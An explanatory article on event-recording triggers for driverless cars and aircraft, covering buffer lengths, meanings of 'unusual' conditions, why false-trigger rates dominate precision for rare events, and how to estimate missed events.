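# On-board triggers for recording unusual operating conditions

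## What is a recording trigger, and what counts as an unusual condition?

A recording trigger is a rule that the computer on board a vehicle or aircraft applies to sensor data as it arrives, to decide which stretches to keep. Vehicles that perceive their surroundings through machine-learned models need such a rule because cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners) produce more data than on-board storage can hold. Most of that data is also of little use. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes common scenarios as massively overrepresented in driving data, while new or dangerous ones appear only occasionally. Engineers mainly lack records of novel conditions, meaning operating conditions absent or barely present in the data they used to build and approve the model.

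On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup. The pickup faced backwards and was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and the car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. Suppose the first car had carried a generic recorder like those in published designs (Waymo's own equipment may work differently).

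### From buffer to review

Every sensor reading first goes into a buffer, a fixed block of memory that holds the most recent seconds or minutes. Once the buffer is full, each new reading overwrites the oldest one. A recorder can instead stop when its memory is full, but it then loses the newest data. Feng, Yao and Atkins (2021), in *Smart Black Box 2.0*, call this the more common strategy in traditional automotive recorders. It is the wrong strategy for a car that meets the odd pickup at the end of a long day, because the memory may already be full.

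At each time step the computer then checks a rule or calculates a score. Wurst, Botsch and Utschick, in *Intelligent Data Recording for Automated Driving*, give a simple rule that fires the trigger when acceleration reaches 0.6 g along the direction of travel or 0.7 g sideways, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The Smart Black Box, the University of Michigan recorder that Feng and colleagues extended, gives every video frame a value between 0 and 1. Its original version calculated an event's value as −log₂ of the event's probability, divided by the largest such value on the list of events. If hard braking had a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a crash, the rarest event on the list, had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the raw values would be 10 and 20, and the scaled values 0.5 and 1.

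That version recognised four events besides normal driving: a cut-in, hard braking, a conflict and a crash. A pickup being towed backwards is none of these, so the frames showing it would have counted as normal until the car braked hard or hit something. The 2021 version instead uses a network that forecasts where each object in the video will be next, and it raises the score when successive forecasts disagree. That score could in principle rise while the pickup was still some way ahead.

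The trigger fires when the score reaches a threshold. The recorder then copies data into permanent storage, from *a* seconds before the trigger fires to *b* seconds after. The black-box mode of NVIDIA's *TextUI Recording Tool* saves 30 seconds on each side of a disengagement, the moment when the automated system gives up control. Until a disengagement occurs, it keeps only the last three recording folders of the session and deletes older ones.

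Because the window reaches backwards, a trigger can fire late and still save the start of an event, as long as the event began no more than *a* seconds before the firing. The buffer limits *a*. In AimRT's *Recording Playback Plugin*, a recorder for robots, a request cannot reach further back than the maximum that the developer configured. Suppose the pickup came into view 20 seconds before contact and only the jolt of the collision fired the trigger. If *a* is 30 seconds, the clip holds the whole approach, but if *a* is 5 seconds, the clip starts 15 seconds too late, and the frames from which the software first formed its wrong prediction may be lost.

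Crash recorders in ordinary cars have often saved too little of what happened before a crash. They store a few signals such as speed, braking and steering, and for years US rules required only the last 5 seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, cites a Virginia Tech study in which those 5 seconds missed the moment the driver began to steer away in 88% of road departures, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of intersection crashes. To cover nine cases in ten, a recorder needed about 6 seconds for a road departure, 12.3 for a rear-end crash and up to 18.6 for an intersection crash, where the events leading to the crash may begin with a driver running a red light. The rule therefore requires 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 200 samples of each signal instead of 10.

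Longer buffers place more demands on the hardware, even for such small amounts of data. The buffer's memory loses its contents without power, and a crash may cut off the battery, so capacitors have to supply the energy to copy the data. Carmakers told the regulator that recording 20 seconds would require more permanent memory and larger capacitors, while a road-safety group replied that the change was mostly software. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) keeps the 20-second requirement but phases it in between September 2028 and September 2031.

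In aviation, the delay can come from people. A cockpit voice recorder has no trigger of the kind described here. It records in a loop until it loses power or someone switches it off. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of its runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over another aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials understood how serious the incident was, the two-hour loop had overwritten the recording of the approach. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) now requires 25 hours of recording on newly built aircraft. A buffer must be longer than the delay between an event and the decision to keep the recording, whether a person or a device makes that decision.

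A single encounter often fires a trigger several times, so the recorder should merge firings that are close together. With 30 seconds recorded on each side, firings at seconds 100, 103 and 111 would make three clips totalling 180 seconds. Merged, they make one clip that runs from second 70 to second 141. The Smart Black Box instead decides where one clip ends and the next begins based on the value of the new frame, the length of the clip so far, and the share of tracked objects in the frame that the clip already contains. When storage fills up, it deletes the clip with the lowest value. A clip's value comes from its best frame, weighted by image quality and with a small bonus for recency, so a single high-value frame can keep a long, otherwise uneventful clip from being deleted.

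Finally, someone reviews the recordings. A false trigger is a recording that turns out to contain nothing of the kind sought. A missed condition is an occurrence of the condition sought that fired no trigger and so was not recorded. Precision is the share of recordings that contain what the engineers sought, recall is the share of occurrences that the recorder caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary moments on which the trigger fires. The trade-offs among these measures depend heavily on how rare the condition is. All three measures also depend on what counts as "unusual", a word the literature uses in at least four ways.

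### Four meanings of "unusual"

One meaning of "unusual" is outside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of stated conditions, such as road type, weather or approach path, in which a system is designed to work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use an ODD for a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees to either side. The ODD also limits the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw, and requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings.

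A situation can fall outside the ODD and be otherwise unremarkable. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026, after repeated incursions into construction zones. If the permit counts as part of the stated conditions, a driverless Waymo on a dry, empty stretch of a familiar freeway was inside its ODD on November 10 and would have been outside it on November 12, even if the road, light and software were the same.

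A condition can also be unusual because it is unlike the training data. Engineers measure this difference with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. An input may differ in appearance, as with fog or glare, or in content, as with an unknown object or a known object in a strange arrangement. A model can still handle such an input correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs until an image classifier got only 38% of them right, but it still correctly labelled one of a cat. Similarly, a driving model might correctly detect a car in a chequered wrap as it passes safely in the next lane on a sunny day.

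The same photographs show why nobody can draw the edge of the training distribution exactly. At a milder setting, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. Anyone who sets a threshold on an OOD score has to choose whether to count those images as outside the distribution.

In a third meaning, an input is unusual if the model gets it wrong. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which its output *f*(*x*) equals the true answer Ω(*x*), whether or not those inputs resemble its training data. Two models trained on the same data will usually have different scopes. One of their examples is an unaltered test photograph of a frog that the classifier gets wrong. A road example would be an ordinary van, parked across a wide street in good light, that the model labels as a car. The van is outside the model's scope even though thousands of similar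 vans were in the training data, the street is inside the ODD, and the error endangers nobody.

Under this definition, the computer would need the true answer to know whether an input is in scope, and it would then hardly need the model. For this reason, Dario and colleagues call the model scope purely theoretical. An on-board trigger can therefore only look for signs of error.

A condition can also count as unusual because it is physically dangerous. Researchers who study recorded driving call an event a near-crash when someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Dangerous events can still be familiar. For example, a driver ahead may brake sharply, and the following vehicle may stop with only a metre to spare, even though the model detects the car ahead and predicts its path correctly. Engineers may already have ten thousand recordings of such scenes. ISO 21448, the international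 standard on hazards that arise without any component failing, treats danger and familiarity separately. As Fertig and Botsch show in *Intelligent Anomaly Recording*, it classifies scenarios both as known or unknown and as hazardous or not hazardous. They want their triggers to find scenarios that are unknown and hazardous.

Except for danger, each of these meanings describes a region in the space of all possible inputs. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope as two overlapping regions inside the ODD. This gives three kinds of threat: inputs outside the ODD, inputs inside it but unlike the training data, and inputs that resemble the training data but that the model gets wrong. The training distribution lies inside the ODD partly by convention. When they checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the position and attitude limits of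 their ODD, only about 64% fell inside, and they removed the rest before training. If they had trained on the whole set, many approaches outside the ODD would have resembled the training data.

The Phoenix pickup belongs to several regions. The software got its motion wrong, which puts it outside the model scope, and the cars hit it. Waymo called the scenario rare, so it was probably also unlike the training data. But it happened in a city where the company was running a normal service, and an ODD defined by streets and weather would not have excluded it.

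Each main kind of trigger is meant to detect a different kind of unusual condition. The last column of the table below covers the four examples that are unusual in only one sense.

| Trigger | What it reads | What it aims at | Example on which it should fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion threshold | Acceleration, time to collision | Physical danger | The sharp stop |
| ODD check | Position, road type, weather | Conditions outside the ODD | The restricted freeway |
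| OOD score | Images, or features inside the model | Inputs unlike the training data | The chequered car |
| Predictive uncertainty | The model's own outputs | Likely errors | The mislabelled van, if the model is unsure |
| Disagreement | Two sensors, two models, or model and driver | Likely errors | The mislabelled van, if the second source is right |

Predictive uncertainty comes in two forms. Epistemic uncertainty stems from a lack of training data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty stems from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as a grey shape at the limit of the camera's resolution, and remains however much data the model is trained on. High epistemic uncertainty can therefore indicate new conditions as well as errors. Engineers often compare a model's output with what the driver or the active system does by running the model in shadow mode, without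 giving it control.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Many methods presented as OOD detectors read the model's internal features or its outputs. Dario and colleagues would move all of these to the model-scope column, because an unusual internal signal may come from an unusual input or from the model processing a normal input poorly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" differently, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model's prediction relies. Here, "model scope" has the meaning Guérin and colleagues gave it, and "OOD score" means any number meant to express distance from the training data.

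Guérin and colleagues argue that errors are the only sensible target, because a safety monitor is meant to stop wrong predictions. That seems right for a monitor, but a recorder has wider uses. A clip of the chequered car is a false trigger when the goal is to find errors, but it helps someone who wants to know what kinds of vehicle the fleet now encounters.

### Sorting triggers by what they compare

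Reis and colleagues classify triggers by the information used in the decision. A data-intrinsic trigger uses only the current data and returns yes or no. It may be rule-based, like the acceleration limits of a crash recorder. It may be semantic, responding to recognised content such as a detected object or an image that matches a text description. Or it may be error-based, responding to a gap between expected and observed behaviour, as on-board diagnostics and shadow mode do. Wurst and colleagues had classified triggers differently, counting driver-versus-system comparisons and discrepancies between sensors as rule-based.

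A dataset-specific trigger takes the current data and the data already collected, and returns a score for how much the new sample differs from the old ones or adds to them. OOD scores are meant to work this way, as are the uncertainty-based methods that Reis and colleagues count under anomaly detection. In practice, they point out, most such methods compare the live stream with a model that was trained months earlier and stays fixed on the road, so the collected data affects the trigger only through that initial training. Triggers that update their baseline for normal conditions while driving exist but are uncommon.

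An acceleration threshold, or an OOD score with a fixed reference, would rate the second collision in Phoenix the same as the first. A trigger with access to the first car's clip could rate the second lower because the fleet already had a similar recording. That would save storage, but an investigator asking why two cars made the same mistake would want both recordings.

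## How do false triggers trade against missed conditions?

Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more instances of the condition sought but also produces more recordings in which it is absent. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) plots false alarms against detection delay for faults in networks of sensor stations, and treats a missed fault as an infinite delay. On a vehicle, a delay longer than the buffer loses the start of the condition, even if the trigger eventually fires.

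How much of the recorded footage is worth watching depends on the trigger's recall, its false-positive rate and how rare the condition is.

### How rarity determines precision

Suppose a share π of all time windows contains the condition. Call the trigger's recall *r* and its false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* windows, the trigger fires correctly on *rπN* and falsely on *f*(1 − π)*N*. Precision is the correct firings divided by all firings:

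precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − π))

Suppose a vehicle meets a condition once in 500 driving hours, and a trigger judges the data in separate 10-second windows. Those 500 hours contain 180,000 windows, one of which contains the condition. A trigger with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a 95% chance of firing on that window, but it would also fire on about 9,000 ordinary ones. Its precision would be about 0.01%.

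To reach 10% precision, the trigger could fire falsely only about nine times in the same 500 hours. Its false-positive rate would need to be near 0.005%, a thousand times lower.

The table gives the steps in between, all at 95% recall. Its last column uses an estimate from *The Smart Black Box* (2019) that a car's cameras and lidar produce up to 1 gigabyte of raw data a second, so a 10-second window can take up 10 gigabytes.

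| False-positive rate | False triggers per hour | False triggers in 500 hours | Precision | Raw data from false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 9,000 | 0.01% | 90 TB |
| 1% | 3.6 | 1,800 | 0.05% | 18 TB |
| 0.1% | 0.36 | 180 | 0.5% | 1.8 TB |
| 0.005% | 0.018 | 9 | 10% | 0.09 TB |

Better recall would hardly change these precisions. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rewritten in odds:

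precision / (1 − precision) = (*r* / *f*) × π / (1 − π)

In the example, the last factor is about 1 in 180,000, so the ratio *r*/*f* has to reach about 20,000 to give a precision of 10%. It starts at only 19. Recall can rise only from 0.95 to 1, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from lowering *f*. *The First Positive* (2022) shows the same effect for a medical test when one person in 250,000 has the condition. Going from no false positives to one per 13,000 healthy people cuts precision from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering the test's recall to 90% reduces precision only slightly further, to 4.5%.

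Computer security faced this problem early. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Even if a detector caught every attack record and fired on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

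Vehicle developers can reach a workable precision, at least when they search stored logs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran automated search rules over 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, as candidate rare scenarios. Human reviewers accepted 30% of those, which implies that the rules selected only about 0.075% of the ordinary miles. The rules used information that an on-board trigger may lack, including automatic labels for objects, maps and predicted motion. They also covered 11 broad categories at once, from construction zones to animals on the road, and any single novel condition is likely to be much rarer than all of those together.

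### Why a good research score can describe an unusable trigger

Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection rarely report precision on data where OOD examples are realistically rare. They most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against false-positive rate as the threshold loosens. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) interprets this area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

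The area under the curve does not depend on how rare the condition is. With an area of 0.999, which most papers would present as close to perfect, a true occurrence would on average score lower than 0.1% of ordinary windows, or 180 windows in the invented example. The area also averages over settings that nobody would use, because the usable false-positive rates, below 0.005%, take up one twenty-thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis.

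Many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall. This describes a particular setting, but one that often produces far too many false triggers for a recorder. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran et al., 2026) presents a detector designed to run in vehicles and flag tracked objects whose position, speed or heading looks wrong. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.877, but to catch 95% of the anomalies it also has to flag 52.8% of the normal objects. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 23.4% of the anomalies.

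Fertig and colleagues tested their detector on one altered object for every normal one. At that ratio, the 1% false-alarm setting has a precision of about 96%, but the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.013% for the invented condition. They conclude that the detector stays functional within a strict false-alarm budget. However, the driving dataset they used has roughly 22 tracked objects in each 20-second scene, or about 4,000 an hour, so a 1% rate means about 40 false alarms an hour, which few review teams would call strict.

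The phrase "false-positive rate at 95% recall" also has two meanings. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, while others treat familiar inputs that way. In the second group, 95% recall means that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs and flags the other 5%. Such a paper can report an excellent figure for a setting that would produce 18 false triggers an hour in the example above. "False-alarm rate" has two meanings as well. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless records that set off an alarm, while *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* uses it for the share of alarms that are false.

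In benchmarks, researchers also tend to choose a new threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, but a vehicle has to use one threshold for everything it meets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a well-known OOD detector, with a single threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. ODIN missed about 4% of the images in one unfamiliar dataset and 51% of those in another, a collection of photographed house numbers. The areas under the ROC curve, 0.99 and 0.90, gave little indication of how large this gap was.

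The area under the precision-recall curve changes with the rarity of novel conditions, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, but it helps only if those conditions are as rare in the test data as in real driving. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5 on a test set that is half novel, but would score about 0.000006 on the invented stream.

False triggers per hour is therefore the better measure. Multiplied by the driving hours, it gives the number of false clips that someone has to store and review, regardless of the mix of examples in the test set. It needs to be reported with recall, because a trigger that never fires has no false triggers but misses every unusual condition.

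Moving a threshold always exchanges one error for the other, but a better score can reduce false triggers without adding misses. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) describes a system that blocks a risky steering manoeuvre before the car carries it out. The first version fired falsely nine times in 5.9 minutes of normal driving, or about 92 times an hour, because its scoring rule counted the model's answer "uncertain" as half a conflict. Treating "uncertain" as no opinion cut the rate to 0.341 a minute, or about 20 an hour, and kept all the detections based on another vehicle's intent.

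Still, 0.341 a minute, or about 20 an hour, corresponds to only two false triggers in 5.9 minutes. If false triggers arrive independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 73 an hour. Estimating the rate reliably would take many hours of ordinary driving, preferably on the kinds of road where the fleet will operate.

### Frames are not events

Some published hourly false-alarm rates count each wrongly flagged video frame as an alarm. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors that learn what is normal in surveillance video and flag the rest. With the threshold set to catch 90% of abnormal frames, the median across all tests was 31,931 false alarms an hour. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 89% of normal frames, close to the 90% that random guessing would flag. The median was still 26,406 when the training and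 test video came from the same dataset.

Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cross the threshold together, so a recorder that merges nearby firings would produce far fewer than 26,406 clips, though they would be very long. It would still keep most of the ordinary footage, so Rashidi is right that the setting is unusable. However, "alarms per hour" is a misleading name for a count of frames that cross the threshold.

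At lower rates, the difference between frames and events matters more. Suppose a trigger fires on 0.1% of ordinary frames, or 36 frames an hour at ten frames a second. Those frames could come from 3.6 seconds of low sun or from 36 separate flickers. If the system records 30 seconds on each side of a trigger, the low sun produces one clip of about a minute, while the flickers could fill more than half the hour.

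Recall has the same problem. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (2016) compares two detectors on two events of two frames each. The first detector catches both frames of one event and neither frame of the other, while the second catches one frame of each. Both have a frame-level recall of 50%, but only the first misses an event. The second is better for a recorder with a buffer, because one firing is enough to save the surrounding seconds. *Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes* (2019) builds this preference into its measure of recall, which gives 90% of the credit for catching at least one frame of an event and the other 10% for the share of the event's frames caught.

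Similar frames also make a test look larger than it is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) estimates that *k* observations that stay correlated over a time τ carry about as much information as *k*/(2τ) independent ones. If a scene typically takes 5 seconds, or 50 frames, to change, an hour's 36,000 frames carry about as much information as 360 independent frames. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of false triggers, but it makes the actual number vary more between drives. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of violence detection in video, therefore treats each video as one unit and resamples whole videos to estimate uncertainty. The equivalent for a vehicle trigger is to resample whole drives.

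### Estimating what the recorder missed

Reviewers see false triggers and can count them, but a missed condition leaves no record because new data soon overwrite the buffer.

Checking that the trigger is usually right when it doesn't fire does not show whether it detects unusual conditions. Axelsson calculated that when attacks are rare, there is almost always no attack when there is no alarm, however poor the detector. In the invented example, a trigger that never fired would be correct for 99.9994% of windows.

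Even developers with complete logs find recall hard to measure. In *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), Waymo describes the task as a search for sparse false negatives in a very large collection of true negatives. The company tunes its detectors for very high recall and has human reviewers remove the false positives. For simplicity, its statistical method then assumes that the detectors miss nothing. Xu and colleagues report the share of candidates that reviewers accepted, but not how many scenarios their search rules missed. They estimate that rare scenarios occur in 0.03% of miles, but if the rules found only half of them, the true figure would be about 0.06%.

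The recorder can also save randomly chosen time windows, whether or not the trigger fires, so that reviewers can check them for conditions the trigger missed. This sample is unbiased, but it seldom includes rare conditions.

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random windows and find no missed condition. If missed conditions occupied a share *p* of all windows, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, so the upper 95% limit on *p* is about 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this "3/*n*" rule, which works for *n* above 30, because some were reporting complication rates of zero after short series of operations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the limit is deliberately pessimistic, and that combining the limits for several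 risks compounds the pessimism.

A limit of 0.1% is almost useless for the invented condition, because it allows 180 missed occurrences in 500 hours, when only one occurrence is expected in total. To lower the limit to one in 180,000 windows, reviewers would have to check 540,000 random windows, or 1,500 hours of video. They would have to check 10.8 million windows to show that the trigger misses no more than 5% of occurrences.

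A larger fleet makes a random sample more likely to include the condition, but it also produces more clips. *The Smart Black Box* assumes that each person drives 660 hours a year. At that rate, 1,000 cars would meet the invented condition about 1,320 times a year. If the recorder kept a random 1% of all windows, the sample would include about 13 occurrences among 2.4 million clips. Even if the trigger had fired on all 13, the result would still be compatible with a miss rate of 20%.

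Reviewers can use their time better by sampling unevenly. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes random sampling as inefficient when one class is extremely rare, and concentrates labelling on the most informative examples. An on-board recorder could keep one in 10 of the windows that scored just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, each missed condition found counts as 10 if it came from the first group and 10,000 if it came from the second. Waymo does something similar for candidates that its detectors have already flagged. Suppose reviewers check 200 of 1,000 candidates and pass 40 to experts, who check 20 of those and confirm five. The estimated total is then 5 × (40/20) × (1,000/200), or 50 events.

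The estimate is least reliable for a condition that the trigger cannot detect at all. Such a condition scores low, so it falls into the thinly sampled group, where finding one example adds 10,000 to the estimate and finding none adds nothing. Confidence intervals can be unreliable for the same reason. In Waymo's simulations of rare events, 90% intervals from two standard methods contained the true rate only about 60% of the time when reviewers had checked few candidates. Intervals from a more conservative method contained it about 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide.

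When two triggers run on the same drives, the events that both catch can help estimate how many both missed. *Capture-recapture methods in epidemiology* traces this idea to animal ecology, from which epidemiologists borrowed it to estimate how many cases their registers had missed.

Suppose that, after reviewers have removed the false triggers, trigger A has found 40 events and trigger B has found 30, with 12 in common. A found 12 of B's 30 events, which suggests that A's recall is 40%. If A's 40 events are 40% of the total, there were 100 events. Together the triggers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so neither found the other 42.

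The estimate is uncertain because these counts are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of case data in the same way, uses Chapman's formula to reduce small-sample bias. Here the formula gives (40 + 1)(30 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1, or about 97 events, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129. Both triggers may therefore have missed as few as 7 events or as many as 71.

The calculation also rests on assumptions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists for disease registers. Both sources must cover the same population, and their cases must be matchable, which is easy for clips with a time stamp. The sources must also be independent, and every case must have the same chance of being caught by a given source. Triggers will often violate these last two assumptions, because striking events tend to set off both triggers and faint ones neither.

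An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 150 events, 50 are striking and 100 are faint. Trigger A catches 70% of the striking events and trigger B catches 50%, and each catches 5% of the faint ones. A again finds 40 events and B finds 30, but about 18 events are now caught by both. Estimating from this overlap gives a total of about 68 events, with about 15 missed by both triggers, although both actually missed about 98.

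*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias. The estimated total is too low when sources tend to catch the same cases, and too high when they tend to catch different ones. Testing for dependence between two sources requires at least a third. With only two, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly. Engineers should therefore pair triggers that work in different ways and treat the result as a probable minimum. Random recordings are a good second source because they are independent of any trigger, although they catch few events.

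**Staged or inserted events.** Engineers can also create the condition themselves, on a test track or by altering recorded data. Because they know when it occurred, they can count directly how often the trigger missed it.

Fertig and colleagues knew of no public driving dataset with labelled anomalies of the kind they wanted, so they added an error of about 5 metres a second to an object's speed at one moment. Their recall of 23.4% at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore for errors of that kind and size. In their tests, larger errors received higher anomaly scores, so a different size would have given a different recall.

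Repeating one staged event adds little to an estimate of recall. Xu and Sankar replayed a real road departure ten times, and their system intervened every time. As they state, the system makes the same decisions in each replay with the same settings, so the ten replays count as one test. Sixty different staged events without a miss would bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, but only for events like those sixty. Staged events cannot include conditions that nobody thought of, which are the ones a novelty trigger is supposed to find.

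### What each error costs

False triggers mostly waste labour and storage. In the first example, one car produces 9,000 false triggers in 500 hours of driving, which would take 150 hours to review at a minute per clip. Waymo reduces the labour by having less specialised reviewers discard the obvious false positives before experts see the rest.

Too many false triggers can also make people stop looking. Axelsson, drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, expected most operators to lose faith in an alarm that is false half the time. Clip reviewers differ from these operators because sorting is their job and they don't have to respond to live events. Waymo's reviewers rejected 70% of the clips they saw and still produced a usable dataset. At a precision of 0.01%, though, anyone would find it hard to stay attentive.

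False triggers can cause misses by filling the vehicle's disk. At 18 clips an hour and 10 gigabytes a clip, a 2-terabyte disk fills in about 11 hours. After that, the recorder has to discard new clips or delete old ones, and either may lose a recording of a real unusual condition.

When a trigger misses a condition, engineers learn of the hazard later, and the delay depends on the size of the fleet. With a recall of 23.4%, a car that meets the invented condition once in 500 hours would need about 2,100 hours on average to record it, or more than three years at 660 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would need a little more than a day, and raising recall to 95% would shorten that to about seven hours. Large fleets can therefore accept a fairly low recall in exchange for fewer false triggers, provided that the misses are random. If the trigger cannot detect the condition at all, adding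 cars will not help record it.

Missed conditions should count more when the fleet is small, when another encounter with the condition could kill someone, and in the first weeks after a software update or a move to a new city, when engineers know least about what the vehicles will encounter. In Phoenix, the second car hit the same pickup within minutes, too soon for a review of the first recording to prevent it. False triggers should count more when storage is tight and vehicles upload rarely, or when the condition is common and mild enough that recording the next occurrence would be just as useful.

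One way to make the choice explicit is to decide how many false triggers, *K*, would be as bad as one missed occurrence. A recorder should then keep a window when the probability that it contains the condition exceeds 1/(*K* + 1). The 5% setting in the first example is worthwhile only if recording one occurrence justifies about 9,500 wasted clips. That would be too many for another picture of an unusual van, but might be acceptable for the first sign of a fault that makes cars drive into towed pickups.

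## What do hard braking and other motion triggers catch?

Motion triggers fire based on how the vehicle moves, regardless of what its cameras show. They need only a few sensor readings and a threshold, and researchers have applied them to millions of recorded trips. They mostly catch physically dangerous situations, which are often of a familiar kind.

### From sensor reading to trigger

The simplest motion trigger compares acceleration with a limit. A car that brakes at 0.65 g loses about 23 km/h every second, so from 50 km/h it stops in about 2.2 seconds and 15 metres.

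A device can measure acceleration directly with an accelerometer or calculate it from changes in speed. *The Harsh Truth* (La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models of device used by insurers in Milan. One reads an accelerometer, and the other estimates acceleration from the change in satellite-derived speed over one second. If a driver brakes at 0.65 g for only half a second, the second method gives an average of about 0.33 g and may miss the event. An accelerometer, however, also responds to gravity, so a car parked on a 10% descent reads as if it were braking at 0.1 g.

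Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. It is high when a driver stamps on the brake and low when the same braking force builds up gradually. Yaw rate is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis, so a swerve appears as a turn one way followed quickly by a turn the other way.

*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) defines the yaw-rate, steering and jerk triggers used in a large US driving study. The yaw-rate trigger fires when a car travelling at 30 mph or more goes from turning at 8 degrees a second in one direction to 8 degrees a second in the other within 0.75 seconds. The steering trigger fires when sideways acceleration changes at more than 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds. The jerk trigger requires the same rate of change in braking for a full second. A car starting from a steady speed would have to reach 1 g of braking to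 set it off, which is about as hard as ordinary tyres can brake on dry asphalt.

Bumps can also set off these triggers. Hitting a kerb or pothole jolts the accelerometer for a fraction of a second, which may be enough to fire a trigger that needs only one reading above the limit. Requiring the signal to last longer screens out short jolts. Hankey and colleagues required sideways acceleration to stay above their limit for 0.2 seconds but accepted a single reading for braking.

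Electrical noise needs a different filter. In a real swerve the yaw rate changes smoothly, so consecutive readings are similar, while noise varies erratically. The study therefore correlated the yaw-rate readings with those one, two and three steps earlier, and discarded the firing if any of the three correlations was negative.

A single faulty sensor can produce most of a trigger's firings. Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, examined about 85,000 yaw-rate firings from the earlier 100-Car Study, about 65,000 of which came from one vehicle. Sudweeks attributed such high counts to faulty hardware or data rather than risky driving, and excluded every vehicle with 800 or more firings. A fleet operator could reduce the effect of a faulty sensor by limiting how many clips one trigger may save on one car.

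### The crash recorder's threshold

The event data recorder, the crash recorder in ordinary cars, has the strictest motion threshold in common use. It must record when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, lengthwise or sideways, under *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) from UNECE, the UN commission that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. An EU act on EUR-Lex adds this regulation to the requirements for approving new types of car. US rules use the same 8 km/h but, as CustomsMobile's *§ 563.3* shows, cover only vehicles that have a recorder.

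A change of 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds is an average acceleration of about 1.5 g, which no ordinary car can reach by braking. Braking at 0.65 g changes the speed by only 3.4 km/h in that time. A trigger with this threshold therefore records impacts but not near-crashes.

It also leaves out some impacts. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 40 km/h hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian and carries the person along, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. The regulation partly covers such cases by also requiring the recorder to save data when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys, or when the car activates an external device to protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet. Cars are not required to have such a device, and the recorder in a car without one may save nothing when the car hits a pedestrian.

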